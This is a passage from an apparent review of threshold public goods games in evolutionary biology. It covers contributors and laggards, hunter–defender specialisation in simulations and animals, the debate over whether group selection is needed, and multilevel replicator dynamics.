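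Finally, each individual in the model has a fixed chance of hunting, whatever the rest of the group does. A hunter that could see three companions setting off would do best to stay at home, and the group would reach the right number of hunters without inherited laggards. Boza and Számadó acknowledge that describing behaviour by two heritable traits is a simplification, but they point to evidence that some individual genes strongly influence switches in behaviour.

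### Later work on the model

Boza later wrote, in the introduction to his dissertation, that selection between groups can favour contributors but that the biological plausibility of such models is questionable. He still kept the conclusion about laggards, and when he summarised the work on threshold games in a set of slides (Boza 2016), he remarked that not all non-cooperators are "full" cheaters.

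The strength of selection also affects whether contributors survive on a lattice. Czárán and Scheuring (2022), in *Weak selection helps cheap but harms expensive cooperation in spatial threshold dilemmas*, simulated contributors and laggards in a threshold game between neighbours. Weak selection, in which payoffs only slightly influence who reproduces, helped contributors when the cost of contributing was low and harmed them when it was high. Boza and Számadó's results at high costs may also depend on how strongly payoffs affect who wins, although they simulated other competition rules too.

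*The Replicator Dynamics for Multilevel Selection in Evolutionary Games* (2018) models group competition with different mathematics and finds that, whenever groups do best with a mixture of contributors and laggards, they end up with fewer contributors than is best.

The model has also been used in the debate on human origins. Bickerton and Szathmáry (2011), in *Confrontational scavenging as a possible source for language and cooperation*, argue that from about two million years ago our ancestors competed with large predators for the carcasses of elephants and similar animals. Stone flakes could cut hides that other scavengers could not yet bite through, so people had several hours to get the meat. A band had to butcher the carcass while holding off its rivals, which took a large majority of its members.

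Bickerton and Szathmáry cite the simulation as encouraging evidence that contributors and laggards can coexist without punishment, and that competition between groups brings the number of contributors closer to the optimum. They describe any hunters beyond the threshold as wasteful. They say that no existing model includes everything their scenario needs, such as communication and punishment.

Their own example leaves little room for beneficial laggards, however. Three of a band's four parties come to the carcass, but without the fourth they are too weak, and everyone who came goes hungry. If all four parties have to come, k is close to n, and Boza and Számadó found that laggards disappear when k equals n. Bickerton and Szathmáry expect the others to notice and punish anyone who avoids the danger, as they might if every absence put the meal at risk.

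Boza and Számadó speculate that a mixture of hunters and laggards could have been useful to early humans, who hunted large animals long before they had stone-tipped weapons. This suggests that a hunt needed several people. As societies grew and their membership became more fluid, the mixture may no longer have been an advantage. They suggest that this could have prompted the norms and institutions that require everybody to contribute, whatever their inclination.

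## Two tasks at once: how hunters and defenders separate

When hunting is the only task in the model, a laggard helps its group only by saving effort. It could help more directly by doing another job while the others hunt. This can happen in the version of Boza and Számadó's simulation with voluntary defence, where the probabilities of hunting and defending evolve separately.

### Four outcomes

Four kinds of population emerged from these simulations. Boza and Számadó illustrate each with one combination of costs and starting levels:

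| Cost of hunting | Cost of defence | Hunting at the start | Defence at the start | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | Hardly anyone does either job |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | Everyone hunts, nobody defends |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | Everyone does both |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Some hunt and others defend |

These differences come from the starting levels as well as the costs. The population in the top row began with no hunters, so in the well-mixed version it would probably have stayed idle at any cost above zero. If hunting is free, a rare hunter loses nothing and hunting can spread from zero.

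Hunting can stay common when hardly anyone defends, but individuals defend readily only where the average chance of hunting is about 0.7 or more. This is because a group's strength in the model depends on its members' payoffs. A group that catches nothing has little strength, so defending it achieves little.

The split between hunters and defenders develops gradually. At first, every individual both hunts and defends with intermediate probabilities. The population then separates into individuals that almost only hunt and others that almost only defend, and this separation persists.

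Boza and Számadó found the split between hunters and defenders only in a narrow range of costs, along the boundaries between the other outcomes. With a defence cost of 0.2, one boundary seems to lie between hunting costs of 0.4 and 0.6. Most individuals did both jobs at 0.4, in a run from Boza's dissertation, and 0.6 is the cost in the table.

Hunters and defenders separated clearly in the well-mixed version. On the lattice, they did so only in special circumstances, and Boza and Számadó suspect that the split is unstable there when groups are small. Each result in this part of the study averages three runs, compared with fifteen in the simulations with compulsory defence. Boza and Számadó report that the runs barely differed, but three is still a small number for locating the edges of a narrow range.

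### Why hunters stay out of the fight

The costs of the two jobs cannot explain the split by themselves. At the costs in the bottom row, doing both jobs costs an individual 0.8, the sum of the separate costs of 0.6 and 0.2. Specialising in a job doesn't make anyone better at it. The total cost to a group with three hunters is therefore the same whether two of them also defend or two other members do.

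A more likely cause is the rule that a group's strength is its fighters' average payoff, however many fight. This is an inference from the published method, and Boza and Számadó did not test it. Suppose three of the five members hunt successfully. A hunter who also fights ends up with a payoff of 0.2, while a fighter who stayed at home ends up with 0.8. The group's strength is 0.44 if all five fight, but 0.80 if only the two who stayed at home fight.

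A hunter who stays out of the fight saves 0.2 and makes its group stronger. A member who stayed at home would also save 0.2 by not fighting, but the group needs at least one fighter. Defence therefore resembles a volunteer's dilemma in which the best volunteer is a member who has not hunted.

This reasoning also suggests why the split needs a fairly high cost of hunting. In a well-mixed population of specialists, groups form at random, and some have too few hunters or no defenders. The share of groups with at least three hunters and at least one defender peaks at 67%, when 71% of the population are hunters. The table compares the average strength of groups in that population with the strength of groups in which everyone does both jobs, assuming that three hunters are needed and that a group with no defenders has a strength of zero.

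| Cost of hunting | Cost of defence | Strength if everyone does both | Average strength with specialists | Result in the simulations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.63 | Everyone does both |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.51 | Most do both |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.51 | Specialists |

When hunting takes little effort, groups of generalists are stronger because they always have enough hunters and defenders. When it takes a lot of effort, groups of specialists are stronger because their fighters have not hunted, while the generalists' fighters are worn out. In the middle row, however, the calculation favours specialists, but Boza's run produced generalists. The rule for fights therefore seems to explain why groups shift from generalists to specialists as hunting takes more effort, but not the exact point at which they shift. That must also depend on competition between individuals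 and on the starting levels.

Competition within groups may explain why specialists are rare on the lattice. At the costs in the bottom row, a defender earns 0.8 and a hunter in the same group earns 0.4, so hunters keep copying defenders until the hunt fails.

### What would happen if numbers counted

If a group's strength were the sum of its fighters' payoffs, a hunter who joined the fight would strengthen the group as long as hunting and fighting together cost less than the benefit b. With a hunting cost of 0.6 and a defence cost of 0.2, groups in which everyone did both jobs would have a strength of 1.0, while groups drawn from the population of specialists would average 0.68. The specialists would be stronger only if hunting cost more than about 0.66. Summing payoffs would therefore remove the advantage of specialising at the costs where Boza and Számadó found the split between hunters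 and defenders.

Larger groups of lions beat smaller ones. A rule that ignores group size fits better where only a few animals can fight at once, such as in the mouth of a burrow.

The split could still evolve if intruders arrive while the hunters are away, because the hunters cannot then defend the territory. Members who stay at home would be useful because they are present, rather than because they are rested. The simulation does not include this conflict, since the hunt and the fight happen one after the other and any member can attend both.

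### Other routes to a division of labour

Biologists who study groups of cells have worked out more generally when a group does better with specialists. In Cooper, Frost and colleagues, in *The evolution of division of labour in structured and unstructured groups*, the groups consist of genetically identical cells that can put effort into keeping the group alive or into reproducing. The starting point is a group in which every cell helps equally. A mutation then makes some cells, the helpers, change their helping effort by Δh, and the rest, the reproducers, change theirs by Δr. For small changes, the group's fitness W changes by approximately

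W_h Δh + W_r Δr + ½ W_hh Δh² + ½ W_rr Δr² + W_hr Δh Δr.

Here W_h is the rate at which fitness rises with the helpers' effort, W_hh measures whether that rate itself rises, and W_hr measures how it depends on the reproducers' effort. Specialists evolve if the total is positive, which can happen in three ways:

- W_h or W_r is not zero, because the cells already differ. For example, a cell with fewer neighbours may lose less by helping.
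- W_hh or W_rr is positive, so gains accelerate with specialisation. Doubling the effort put into one job then more than doubles the result, or doing both jobs at once makes each harder. Some cyanobacteria have this second problem, because the oxygen from photosynthesis destroys the enzymes they use to take nitrogen from the air.
- W_hr is negative enough that the group gains when helpers do more and reproducers do less at the same time, even if either change alone would be harmful.

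The last of these can work where limits on sharing direct help to the right cells. *Topological constraints in early multicellularity favor reproductive division of labor* (Yanni, Jacobeen and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with four cells in a ring. Each cell divides one unit of effort between upkeep and reproduction. It keeps a third of the upkeep it produces and gives a third to each neighbour. Its output is its reproductive effort multiplied by the upkeep it ends up with.

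If all four cells divide their effort evenly, each produces ½ × ½ and the group produces 1. If two opposite cells do only upkeep and the others only reproduce, each reproducer receives two-thirds of a unit of upkeep, and the group produces 4/3. Both pairs have to specialise for output to rise, because if only one does while the other continues to divide its effort evenly, output falls to 5/6. In the formula, each pair's change subtracts 1/6, and the interaction between the two changes adds 2/3.

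The ring helps because a helper's neighbours are both reproducers, so two-thirds of its upkeep goes to reproducers. If all four cells shared equally with one another, only half would go to reproducers, and the specialists would produce 1, the same as the generalists. In the ring, specialists do better even when returns diminish. Yanni and colleagues calculate that if doubling a cell's effort multiplies the result by only about 1.87, the specialists produce 1.33 and the generalists 1.15.

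This advantage depends on the cells taking the right roles. If each cell in the ring chose its role by tossing a coin, the group would produce only 2/3 on average, because helpers would often be next to other helpers. Cooper and colleagues proved that random specialisation fails in this way in any group structure unless returns accelerate. Some signal or cue has to coordinate the cells, but Cooper and colleagues doubt that one would usually exist before specialists did.

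They also found that a group without limits on sharing can evolve coordinated specialists if returns are linear and a helper's work benefits the average groupmate more than the helper itself. In a group of five, the helper must give away more than 80% of what it produces. A defended territory benefits all five equally, so the defender's groupmates receive exactly 80% of the benefit. If the same reasoning applies to animals, this route would narrowly fail for territorial defence.

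The hunters and defenders in the well-mixed simulation do not coordinate either, since they inherit their roles and their groups form at random. The mathematics of cell groups does not apply directly to them, but it suggests looking for something that makes doing both jobs worse than doing one. The rule for deciding fights has this effect, because members who have hunted fight less well.

Specialists can also evolve when rare types have an advantage. Vásárhelyi (2015), in *Evolution of heritable behavioural differences*, modelled a joint task with two subtasks. Each group member chooses one subtask without seeing the others' choices, and the group does best when its members divide evenly between the two. Individuals inherit a tendency to choose one subtask and a set of skills. Being more skilled at one subtask makes the other harder.

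In simulations of 1,000 individuals playing in groups of seven, populations could first evolve towards an even mixture of the two subtasks, with every individual doing both, and then split into two kinds of specialist, each about half the population. This process, called evolutionary branching, resembles the sequence that Boza and Számadó observed. In Vásárhelyi's model, though, the reason is clear, since a specialist gives up less payoff to do its job than a generalist does.

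The split also depended on how groups shared their earnings. When they shared equally, specialists evolved only under a narrow set of conditions. A population in which everyone did the same subtask usually stayed that way, because mutants that only occasionally did the other one earned less. Specialists evolved more readily when each subtask received half of the earnings, shared among those who did it. For example, if a group earned 1 and two of its seven members did one subtask while five did the other, the two would get 0.25 each and the five 0.1 each. Vásárhelyi knows of good evidence for this kind of sharing only in humans.

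Hunters in the threshold game also gain when they are slightly scarce, but that gives the laggards no reason to defend the territory. Su, Zhou and Wang (2019), in *Evolutionary multiplayer games on graphs with edge diversity*, assigned individuals to different subtasks in advance and found that cooperation then spread more easily. Dividing the work may therefore help cooperation, but their model does not explain how the division arises.

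### Wings and centres in the lion hunt

The best evidence that lions divide work concerns their roles within a hunt. In *Cooperative hunting in lions*, Stander (1992) analysed 486 coordinated hunts by four prides in Etosha National Park. Some lionesses, which he called wings, circled the prey, while others, called centres, lay in wait. Wings stalked an average of 320 metres and centres 30.

An observer who measured only how far each lioness moved would probably have mistaken the centres for laggards. In the Serengeti, Scheel and Packer counted lions as refraining from a hunt when they stalked only a short distance and took no part in its final stages, but the Etosha centres did take part in those stages. In the pride that Stander watched most, wings usually started the chase and centres joined it. Centres made 29 of their 34 captures by ambush, usually of prey fleeing from another lioness,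 so staying still was part of their role.

The lionesses kept to their preferred positions from hunt to hunt. When more than half of those present were in their preferred role, 17% of hunts succeeded, compared with 7% otherwise. The 7% figure comes from 61 hunts, or about four kills, and the lionesses present may have differed in other ways between the two sets of hunts. The relationship remained when Stander allowed for the size of the hunting group.

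Preferences were also flexible. One lioness usually hunted on the right when the pride's regular left-winger was present, but more often on the left when that lioness was absent. In 145 hunts by this pair, each lioness's position depended on the other's, apparently so that the prey stayed between them. Inherited roles like those in the simulation would not adjust like this.

The four lionesses that usually played centre weighed about 143 kilograms on average, compared with 131 for the eight wings. Extra weight might help a centre stop a large animal as it runs past, although Stander called this explanation speculative. If it is right, the roles depend partly on differences between individuals that exist before the hunt, as in the first of the three routes for cells.

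These roles do not necessarily involve equal effort or risk. Centres walked much less, and catching prey was not very dangerous. Stander saw no lioness hurt in 63 kills of adult springbok, and only two hurt, both slightly, in 25 kills of larger prey. Centres could therefore have the easier job, even though the hunt depends on them.

### Do animals that hold back in one job do more in another?

Stander's lions divided up a single task, whereas the two-task model predicts that an individual that hunts little will defend more. Thorley, Mendonça and colleagues (2018), in *No task specialization among helpers in Damaraland mole-rats*, define an animal as specialised only if doing more of one job goes with doing less of another. An animal that does more of everything is more helpful, but it isn't a specialist.

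Grinnell's limited records of hunting by lions did not support the prediction. Biologists have tested the idea more thoroughly in animals that raise young cooperatively, whose helpers do several jobs.

Damaraland mole-rats live underground in southern Africa, in groups where most members help one breeding pair. Thorley and colleagues watched 116 captive helpers from 35 groups for ten 12-hour sessions each, over about a year and a half. Every four minutes, they recorded what each animal was doing. They tested whether animals that did more of one job did less of another.

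Mole-rats showed no trade-off between tasks. Females that did more digging and sand-clearing also built nests more often (a correlation of 0.31) and carried more food (0.16). Males that did more digging and sand-clearing also carried more food (0.24). Age explained much of the variation, since helping increased during the first year and later declined. Earlier researchers, who thought mole-rats came in different types, had mostly compared animals of different ages without following them as they grew up.

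These results count against the idea that laggards make up for their idleness in one task by working at another, because the mole-rats that dug least also tended to do little else. The study is not a direct test of the simulation, since the mole-rats were not in a threshold game or competing with other groups, but it does show that laggards need not have a second job.

Meerkats show a similar pattern. Thorley and colleagues report that every helper does the full range of jobs and that earlier work found no evidence that individuals specialise, though females do more babysitting and pup feeding and males do more sentinel duty. Individual females also differ consistently in how much they help. Carter, English and Clutton-Brock (2014) found in *Cooperative personalities and social niche specialisation in female meerkats* that these differences did not predict which females would later become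 dominant. Females seemed to change their behaviour when they became dominant, much as the male babblers did after rising in rank.

The simulation also assumes that offspring inherit their parents' tendencies almost exactly. Houslay, Nielsen and Clutton-Brock, in *Contributions of genetic and non-genetic sources to variation in cooperative behaviour*, tested how far this holds for babysitting, pup feeding and sentinel duty, using 30 years of records on more than 1,800 wild meerkats and a family tree up to ten generations deep. Individuals differed consistently in all three jobs. Genes accounted for a substantial part of these consistent differences but only a small part of the total variation, so the heritability of each job was low. Natural selection could therefore change how much meerkats help, but more slowly than in the simulation.

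Helpers in the cooperative African cichlid *Neolamprologus pulcher* seem to respond mainly to what the group needs at the time. They dig sand out of shelters and drive off predators that eat eggs. In *Task allocation in a cooperative breeder reflects current needs, not early-life experience*, Ferreira and Taborsky (2025) raised 30 helpers for five months in groups that needed a lot of digging, a lot of defence or both. They then moved each fish to a new group and tested it four times, varying the need for each job.

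All 30 fish defended at least once and 29 dug at least once. On an index where 1 means a fish divides its effort exactly as the population does, the typical score was between 0.84 and 0.89, no different from chance, so there was no sign of specialists. The conditions in which the fish grew up had no detectable effect, but with only ten fish raised in each condition, the experiment could have missed small differences. The fish defended more when two predators were close than when one was far away, and they were more likely to dig when the shelter needed clearing and the need for defence was low than in the opposite situation.

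Bruintjes and Taborsky (2011) suggested that large differences in size among helpers might predispose some of these fish to particular jobs. If so, a helper would change jobs as it grew, rather than being born a digger or a defender. The two-task model does not capture this, because its individuals do not grow or age.

Naked mole-rats are a stronger candidate for having specialists. One study found that animals that spent more time on pup care did less work and colony defence, and that differences between individuals were stable over time. Thorley and colleagues doubt that this shows lasting specialisation, because the study's researchers measured the trade-off over days rather than months and did not make the animals' ages clear.

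The closest match to the model's prediction comes from noisy miners, Australian birds whose helpers feed chicks and mob predators that approach the nest. In one study, 18% of helpers only mobbed, 22% only fed the chicks and 60% did both. Birds that fed the chicks a lot often did little mobbing, and vice versa. An observer who counted only feeding visits would therefore have classed some defenders as laggards. Thorley and colleagues would accept this as specialisation if the same birds kept to the same jobs over several breeding attempts.

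## Whether the mixture needs selection between groups

On the balance view, selection between individuals is enough to maintain a mix of contributors and laggards. In the standard model behind this view, a large population divides at random into many small groups, each group plays the threshold game, and the members leave offspring in proportion to their payoffs. The offspring then mix and form new groups. Biologists call this the structured deme model, a deme being a local breeding population. Critics object that the model includes unacknowledged selection between groups, because groups with enough contributors leave more offspring than groups without.

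### The objection

The model builds on work by David Sloan Wilson, who also saw group selection in the lion experiments. In *A Theory of Group Selection*, Wilson (1976) pointed out that most organisms spend most of their lives in a much smaller area than they cover when they disperse. A caterpillar lives on one or a few plants, but as a butterfly it crosses whole fields. Wilson used the term "trait groups" for the small sets of individuals that affect one another.

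Suppose a warning call changes the caller's fitness by d and each groupmate's by g. If the whole population is one group, calling spreads only if d is greater than g, because callers have to outdo the groupmates they help. If callers and silent animals live in entirely separate groups, calling spreads whenever it raises the group's total fitness. Wilson found that if groups form at random, calling spreads whenever d is positive, however much more the groupmates gain.

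In the threshold game, d changes with the share of contributors, but the random-group rule has the same form. Contributing spreads when the chance of being pivotal is above c/b, that is, when it raises the contributor's own average payoff. A contributor still gets 0.3 less than every laggard in its group. The next table shows this for the running example, assuming that each individual's number of offspring is one plus its payoff.

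| Contributors in the group | Offspring per contributor | Offspring per laggard | Offspring of the whole group | Contributors' share before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 4.7 | 20% → 15% |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1 | 4.4 | 40% → 32% |
| 3 | 1.7 | 2 | 9.1 | 60% → 56% |
| 4 | 1.7 | 2 | 8.8 | 80% → 77% |

The share of contributors falls within every mixed group. They survive in the population because groups with three or four contributors leave about twice as many offspring as groups with one or two. At the stable mixture of 66% contributors, selection within groups lowers their share at a rate of 0.054, and selection between groups raises it at the same rate.

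Wilson (2017), in *Reaching a New Plateau for the Acceptance of Multilevel Selection*, argues that if a behaviour benefits the group but does not evolve by selection within groups, it must evolve by selection between them. If he is right, the balance view is already a group-selection view.

### The reply: compare strangers

Károlyi and Scheuring answered the objection by removing the stage in which whole groups reproduce. In their model, individuals play with random neighbours and then compete one-on-one with strangers.

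1. Each individual plays the threshold game with n − 1 others drawn at random, and everyone plays equally often.
2. Two individuals are then drawn from the whole population. In a large population they have almost certainly played in different groups.
3. One of them may switch to the other's strategy. The probability is 1/2 + (s/2) × (the other's payoff − its own payoff)/D, where s is the strength of selection, between 0 and 1, and D is the largest payoff difference possible in the game.
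4. When a contributor meets a laggard, either may switch. Subtracting one probability from the other cancels the halves and leaves s times the payoff gap, divided by D.
5. Averaging over all the groupmates the two might have had turns the gap into the difference between the contributors' average payoff and the laggards'.

The result is

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[b · C(n − 1, k − 1) x^(k−1) (1 − x)^(n−k) − c],

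multiplied by s/D, which affects only the speed of change. This is the equation of the structured deme model, with the same tipping point and the same stable mixture.

The running example shows why it balances. At the stable mixture, contributors' groups succeed 88.5% of the time and laggards' 58.5%, and the results of two strangers are independent:

| Contributor's group | Laggard's group | How often | Contributor's lead |
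| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 51.8% | −0.3 |
| Succeeds | Fails | 36.7% | +0.7 |
| Fails | Succeeds | 6.7% | −1.3 |
| Fails | Fails | 4.8% | −0.3 |

The contributor is behind in almost two-thirds of the meetings, but its average lead is zero because its wins are larger than most of its losses.

The result therefore depends on individuals responding to the size of the gap. Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, derived the same equation from a different copying rule, in which individuals copy only those better off than themselves, with a probability proportional to the gap. Boza and Számadó used this rule in their simulations, which helps explain why their results without group contests matched the equations so closely. Fontanari also showed that the equation fails if the chance of copying is not proportional to the gap.

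If individuals always copied whoever had just done better, by however little, contributors in the running example would die out even if contributing cost almost nothing. This is because a contributor is ahead in at most 47% of its meetings with laggards, whatever the share of contributors.

### Simulations and population density

Károlyi and Scheuring checked the equation by simulating 2,000 individuals with a selection strength of 0.6. They repeatedly formed two random groups, picked one member from each and compared their payoffs. They averaged ten runs for each combination of group size and threshold. They took the tipping point to be the starting share of contributors from which half the runs ended with no contributors. The tipping points and stable shares were nearly identical to those from the equation, so the result does not depend on an infinite population or very strong selection.

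They then let the population thin out. Individuals live at a fixed number of sites, some of which are empty because of deaths, and an empty site has the same effect on its neighbours as a laggard, since nobody there contributes. The equation therefore fixes the share of *sites* that hold contributors. As the population thins, the same number of contributors makes up more of the living. In the running example this gives:

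| Sites occupied | Stable share of contributors among the living | Share needed at the start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 66% | 34% |
| 80% | 83% | 42% |
| 66% | 100% | 51% |
| 40% | 100% | 84% |
| Below 34% | 0% | Impossible |

As the population gets sparser, contributors become more common and then take over, but eventually they vanish because three of them are hardly ever near one another. With k = 1 they never vanish, since one is always enough. The last column also shows that a sparse population is harder to convert to contributing, even though it holds more contributors once converted. In one pair of simulations with six players, a threshold of three and a cost of 0.2, contributors started as half the population. They survived when 80% of sites were occupied but died out when 27% were, where, according to the equation, they need a starting share of nearly three-quarters.

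Random variation in group size can likewise raise or lower the share of contributors. With an average of 12 players and a threshold above one, moderate variation raised it, while larger variation lowered it again because some groups then had fewer members than the threshold.

Károlyi and Scheuring suggest testing the density result in microbes, where a rise in the production of a shared substance could be a sign that production is about to collapse. They also note that cooperative breeding in birds is more common in harsher and less predictable habitats, though they call the link between such observations and their model rather loose. In the model, every individual gets the full benefit at any density. If the good is food, each individual gets more when the population is sparser, and the pattern could change.

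### What remains a matter of definition

The reply shows that the mixture does not need groups that form together, reproduce as units and dissolve, but it still needs small random sets of neighbours. Károlyi and Scheuring acknowledge that if each individual interacted with an enormous number of others, everybody would meet the same proportion of contributors and laggards would win. Contributors persist because their neighbourhoods contain more contributors than laggards' do, if only because each contributor is part of its own neighbourhood. At the stable mixture, a contributor's set of five contains 3.65 contributors on average and a laggard's contains 2.65.

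Wilson's 1970s definition of a group was broad enough to include "continuous" trait groups, in which each plant or territorial animal is the centre of its own group and interacts only with its immediate neighbours.

Godfrey-Smith (2006), in *Local Interaction, Multilevel Selection, and Evolutionary Transitions*, rejects this extension. He argues that selection between groups requires a population to divide non-arbitrarily into groups, with each individual belonging, at least approximately, to only one. A grid where everyone interacts with four neighbours doesn't divide this way, because my neighbour's neighbours are mostly not mine. If each individual and its four neighbours are treated as a group, every individual belongs to five groups, and its offspring count towards all of them. In four of those groups, three-quarters of the interactions that affect its success are with outsiders. By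 his criterion, a population of overlapping neighbourhoods has no selection between groups, even though contributors in it benefit from being near other contributors.

When the groups are separate, both descriptions give the same prediction. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2002), in *Individualist and Multi-level Perspectives on Selection in Structured Populations*, proved this for any game played in groups of fixed size. One description lists the offspring of each type in each kind of group, as in the second and third columns of the offspring table. The other lists each group's total and how its members divide it, as in the last two columns. Each can be calculated from the other, so measuring offspring could not favour either.

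Kerr and Godfrey-Smith recommend switching between the individualist and multilevel perspectives, because each makes some facts easier to see. To find out whether contributing is advantageous, they imagine the last individual to join a group and ask which choice would leave it better off. This comparison is reliable when groups form at random, and in the threshold game it gives the pivot condition directly. Group totals help show whether contributing is altruistic. Wilson and the philosopher Elliott Sober define altruism as behaviour that lowers an individual's fitness relative to its groupmates and raises the group's. Each added contributor lowers the group's total fitness unless it is the third, so contributing in a threshold game does not consistently meet their definition.

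Sober and Wilson accept that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, but argue that only the one with groups captures the causes. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith leave that claim open. The claim is about what counts as an explanation, and both sides would expect the same share of contributors in every generation.

Kin selection can also explain the same change. Groupmates drawn at random are unrelated on average, so their gains have zero weight, and contributing is self-interested. Wilson wrote in his thesis that kin selection could explain every trait his model could, though he thought his model widened the range of situations in which such traits evolve. This agrees with West and Griffin.

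The agreement also covers groups that are not formed at random. Schonmann, Vicente and Caticha (2012), in *Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow*, treat group and kin selection together in populations with migration between groups. They argue that biologists came to see even modest migration as a serious obstacle to altruism because most models covered only pairs and linear public goods games.

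Averaging over random groups leads to the same mixture whatever one calls it, and the mixture's average payoff is well below the best group's. The group-advantage view of laggards requires a stronger assumption, that groups persist and displace one another, as they do in Boza and Számadó's simulation.

### Competing with groupmates

Károlyi and Scheuring's result relies on comparing strangers. Hilbe (2011), in *Local Replicator Dynamics*, studied the opposite case, in which individuals play in random groups of N and copy only members of their own group. His games are between pairs, with each member playing every other. The outcome follows the ordinary replicator equation, but with altered payoffs. If A is the table of payoffs and Aᵀ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged, the equation uses

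A − (A + Aᵀ)/N.

Because of the subtracted term, a strategy can spread either by earning more or by making its co-players earn less. In one of Hilbe's examples, a cooperator earns 10 against another cooperator and 1 against a defector, while a defector earns 9 against a cooperator and 0 against another defector. An individual therefore always earns more by cooperating. Yet in a group of three cooperators and one defector, the defector averages 9 and the cooperators 7, so the cooperators copy the defector. In groups of four, defection takes over the whole population. The distortion shrinks as groups grow, because one member then has little effect on the others' payoffs.

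His proof does not cover public goods games. But in the threshold game a laggard always earns exactly c more than a contributor in its own group, so if all copying took place within groups, contributors would die out whatever the cost c.

Real animals and people probably compete with both groupmates and strangers. If a fraction h of comparisons are within the group and the rest are with strangers, the contributors' average lead is (1 − h) times b times the chance of being pivotal, minus c. This is equivalent to raising the cost from c to c/(1 − h). In the running example, if one comparison in ten is with a groupmate, the stable share of contributors falls from 66% to 62%. If one in five is, the effective cost reaches the collapse cost of 0.375, and beyond that no mixture survives.

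This is the most serious weakness in the balance view. Cells in a well-stirred culture may compete almost entirely with strangers, but lionesses stay with the same companions for years. Hilbe finds copying within groups more natural for people, who can see how their everyday partners are doing and have little reason to compare themselves with strangers. He also doubts that people copy blindly, and a pivotal hunter has good reason not to copy a laggard.

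### Neighbours and networks

Individuals that stay in one place also tend to meet the same neighbours repeatedly. Mikkelsen and Bach (*Threshold Games and Cooperation on Multiplayer Graphs*, 2016) simulated the threshold game with 300 players on several kinds of network, including rings, random networks and imitations of human social networks. Each player had its own probability of contributing and played in groups made up of one player and that player's direct contacts. After each round, a player raised its probability if the contributors it had met had earned more than the non-contributors, and lowered it otherwise.

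Most networks lowered the collapse cost below its value in a well-mixed population, and it fell furthest when connections were as local as possible. Mikkelsen and Bach attribute this to chance, which can push a mixture below the tipping point but cannot revive a population without contributors. When a player's contacts are also each other's contacts, each player deals with few distinct individuals, and the population fluctuates like a much smaller one. They estimated this effective size from the number of contacts, the contacts' contacts and how often these overlapped. Their estimate correlated at 0.7 with the size of the well-mixed population that behaved most similarly.

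This finding appears to conflict with Boza and Számadó's lattice simulation, in which contributors survived at every cost tested when groups competed. However, the models differ in more than their spatial layout, because Mikkelsen and Bach's groups overlapped and never replaced one another. The comparison suggests that competition between groups protected the contributors, and that staying near the same individuals is not enough to protect them. Comparisons between players who had shared a group may also have favoured the laggards, as in Hilbe's model, though Mikkelsen and Bach did not separate this effect from chance.

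Whether helping neighbours can evolve also depends on the order of births and deaths. Grafen and Archetti explain why it can when an individual dies first and its neighbours compete for the empty place, but not when an individual reproduces first and its offspring displaces a neighbour. On a grid where each site has four neighbours, rivals for an empty place live two steps apart, so an individual that helps its immediate neighbours does not directly help those rivals.

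Luo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of continuous public goods games in structured populations*, used the death-first rule on regular networks, where everyone has the same number of neighbours. Players could invest any amount from nothing to a maximum. In the linear game with groups of five, investment evolved to the maximum if b/c was above 3.57, where b is the total return on one full investment. Random groups would require b/c above 5, so this kind of structure helps contributors.

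When benefits were S-shaped, the results resembled the three families of threshold game. With a low threshold, investment settled at a stable intermediate level from any starting point. A middling threshold added a tipping point below that level. With a high threshold, only a tipping point remained, and investment went to either zero or the maximum. Simulations of 10,000 individuals on a grid matched the mathematical results.

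In these populations, however, everybody had the same intermediate level, apart from small mutations. If we put the running example's values into their formula, with a steepness of 5 and the curve centred on three full contributions, a population that starts above 48% of the maximum investment settles at 72%. Each individual then averages 0.74, more than in the mixture of contributors and laggards. A lasting split between the two types may therefore require an all-or-nothing job, such as turning up for a hunt.

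## Whether competition between groups reaches the best mixture

On the group-advantage view, competition between lasting groups brings them to the best mixture of contributors and laggards. In Boza and Számadó's lattice simulation, it did so exactly when only groups competed. Daniel Cooney's *The Replicator Dynamics for Multilevel Selection in Evolutionary Games* cites their work as evidence that selection leads to the optimal share of contributors. Groups in Cooney's own model also compete on average payoff, but when a mixture is best, the population never reaches it, however strong the competition.

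### Very many, very large groups

The model describes a huge number of groups, each with a huge number of members. Here x stands for the share of contributors in a single group. Two processes change the population:

- Inside each group, members with higher payoffs reproduce faster, and each offspring replaces a random member of the same group. If laggards always earn more than their contributing groupmates, every mixed group gradually loses contributors.
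- Whole groups also copy themselves, faster if their average payoff is higher. The copy has the same share of contributors as the original and replaces a random group.

The number λ (lambda) measures the strength of competition between groups relative to competition inside them. It depends on how often groups copy themselves and on how strongly payoffs affect copying at each level. If payoffs matter equally at both levels, λ = 10 means that a group copies itself about ten times as often as one of its members reproduces.

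Let f be the density of groups with a share x of contributors, G(x) the average payoff in such a group, Ḡ the average of G over all groups, and π(x) a laggard's lead over a contributor in the same group. Then

∂f/∂t = ∂/∂x [x(1 − x) π(x) f] + λ f (G(x) − Ḡ).

The first term moves each group towards fewer contributors, at the speed given by the ordinary replicator equation. The second term is a replicator equation for groups, in which groups with above-average payoffs become more common. The model has no mutation or migration.

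### When contributors alone are best, and when a mixture is

Cooney took the payoffs from two-player games that each group member plays against every other member. In one family of these games, laggards always earn more than contributors in the same group, and a group's average payoff exceeds that of an all-laggard group by γx − x², where x is the fraction of contributors and γ sets how much contributing helps the group.

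If γ is 2 or more, groups made up entirely of contributors are best. Weak competition between groups then leaves no contributors, while strong competition brings the population close to full contribution. If γ is between 1 and 2, groups with a share γ/2 of contributors are best, but the population's share approaches only γ − 1 as λ grows without limit.

| γ | Best share of contributors | Payoff of the best group | Share approached as λ grows | Payoff approached |
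| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 1.8 | 90% | 0.81 | 80% | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 75% | 0.56 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | 60% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.20 |
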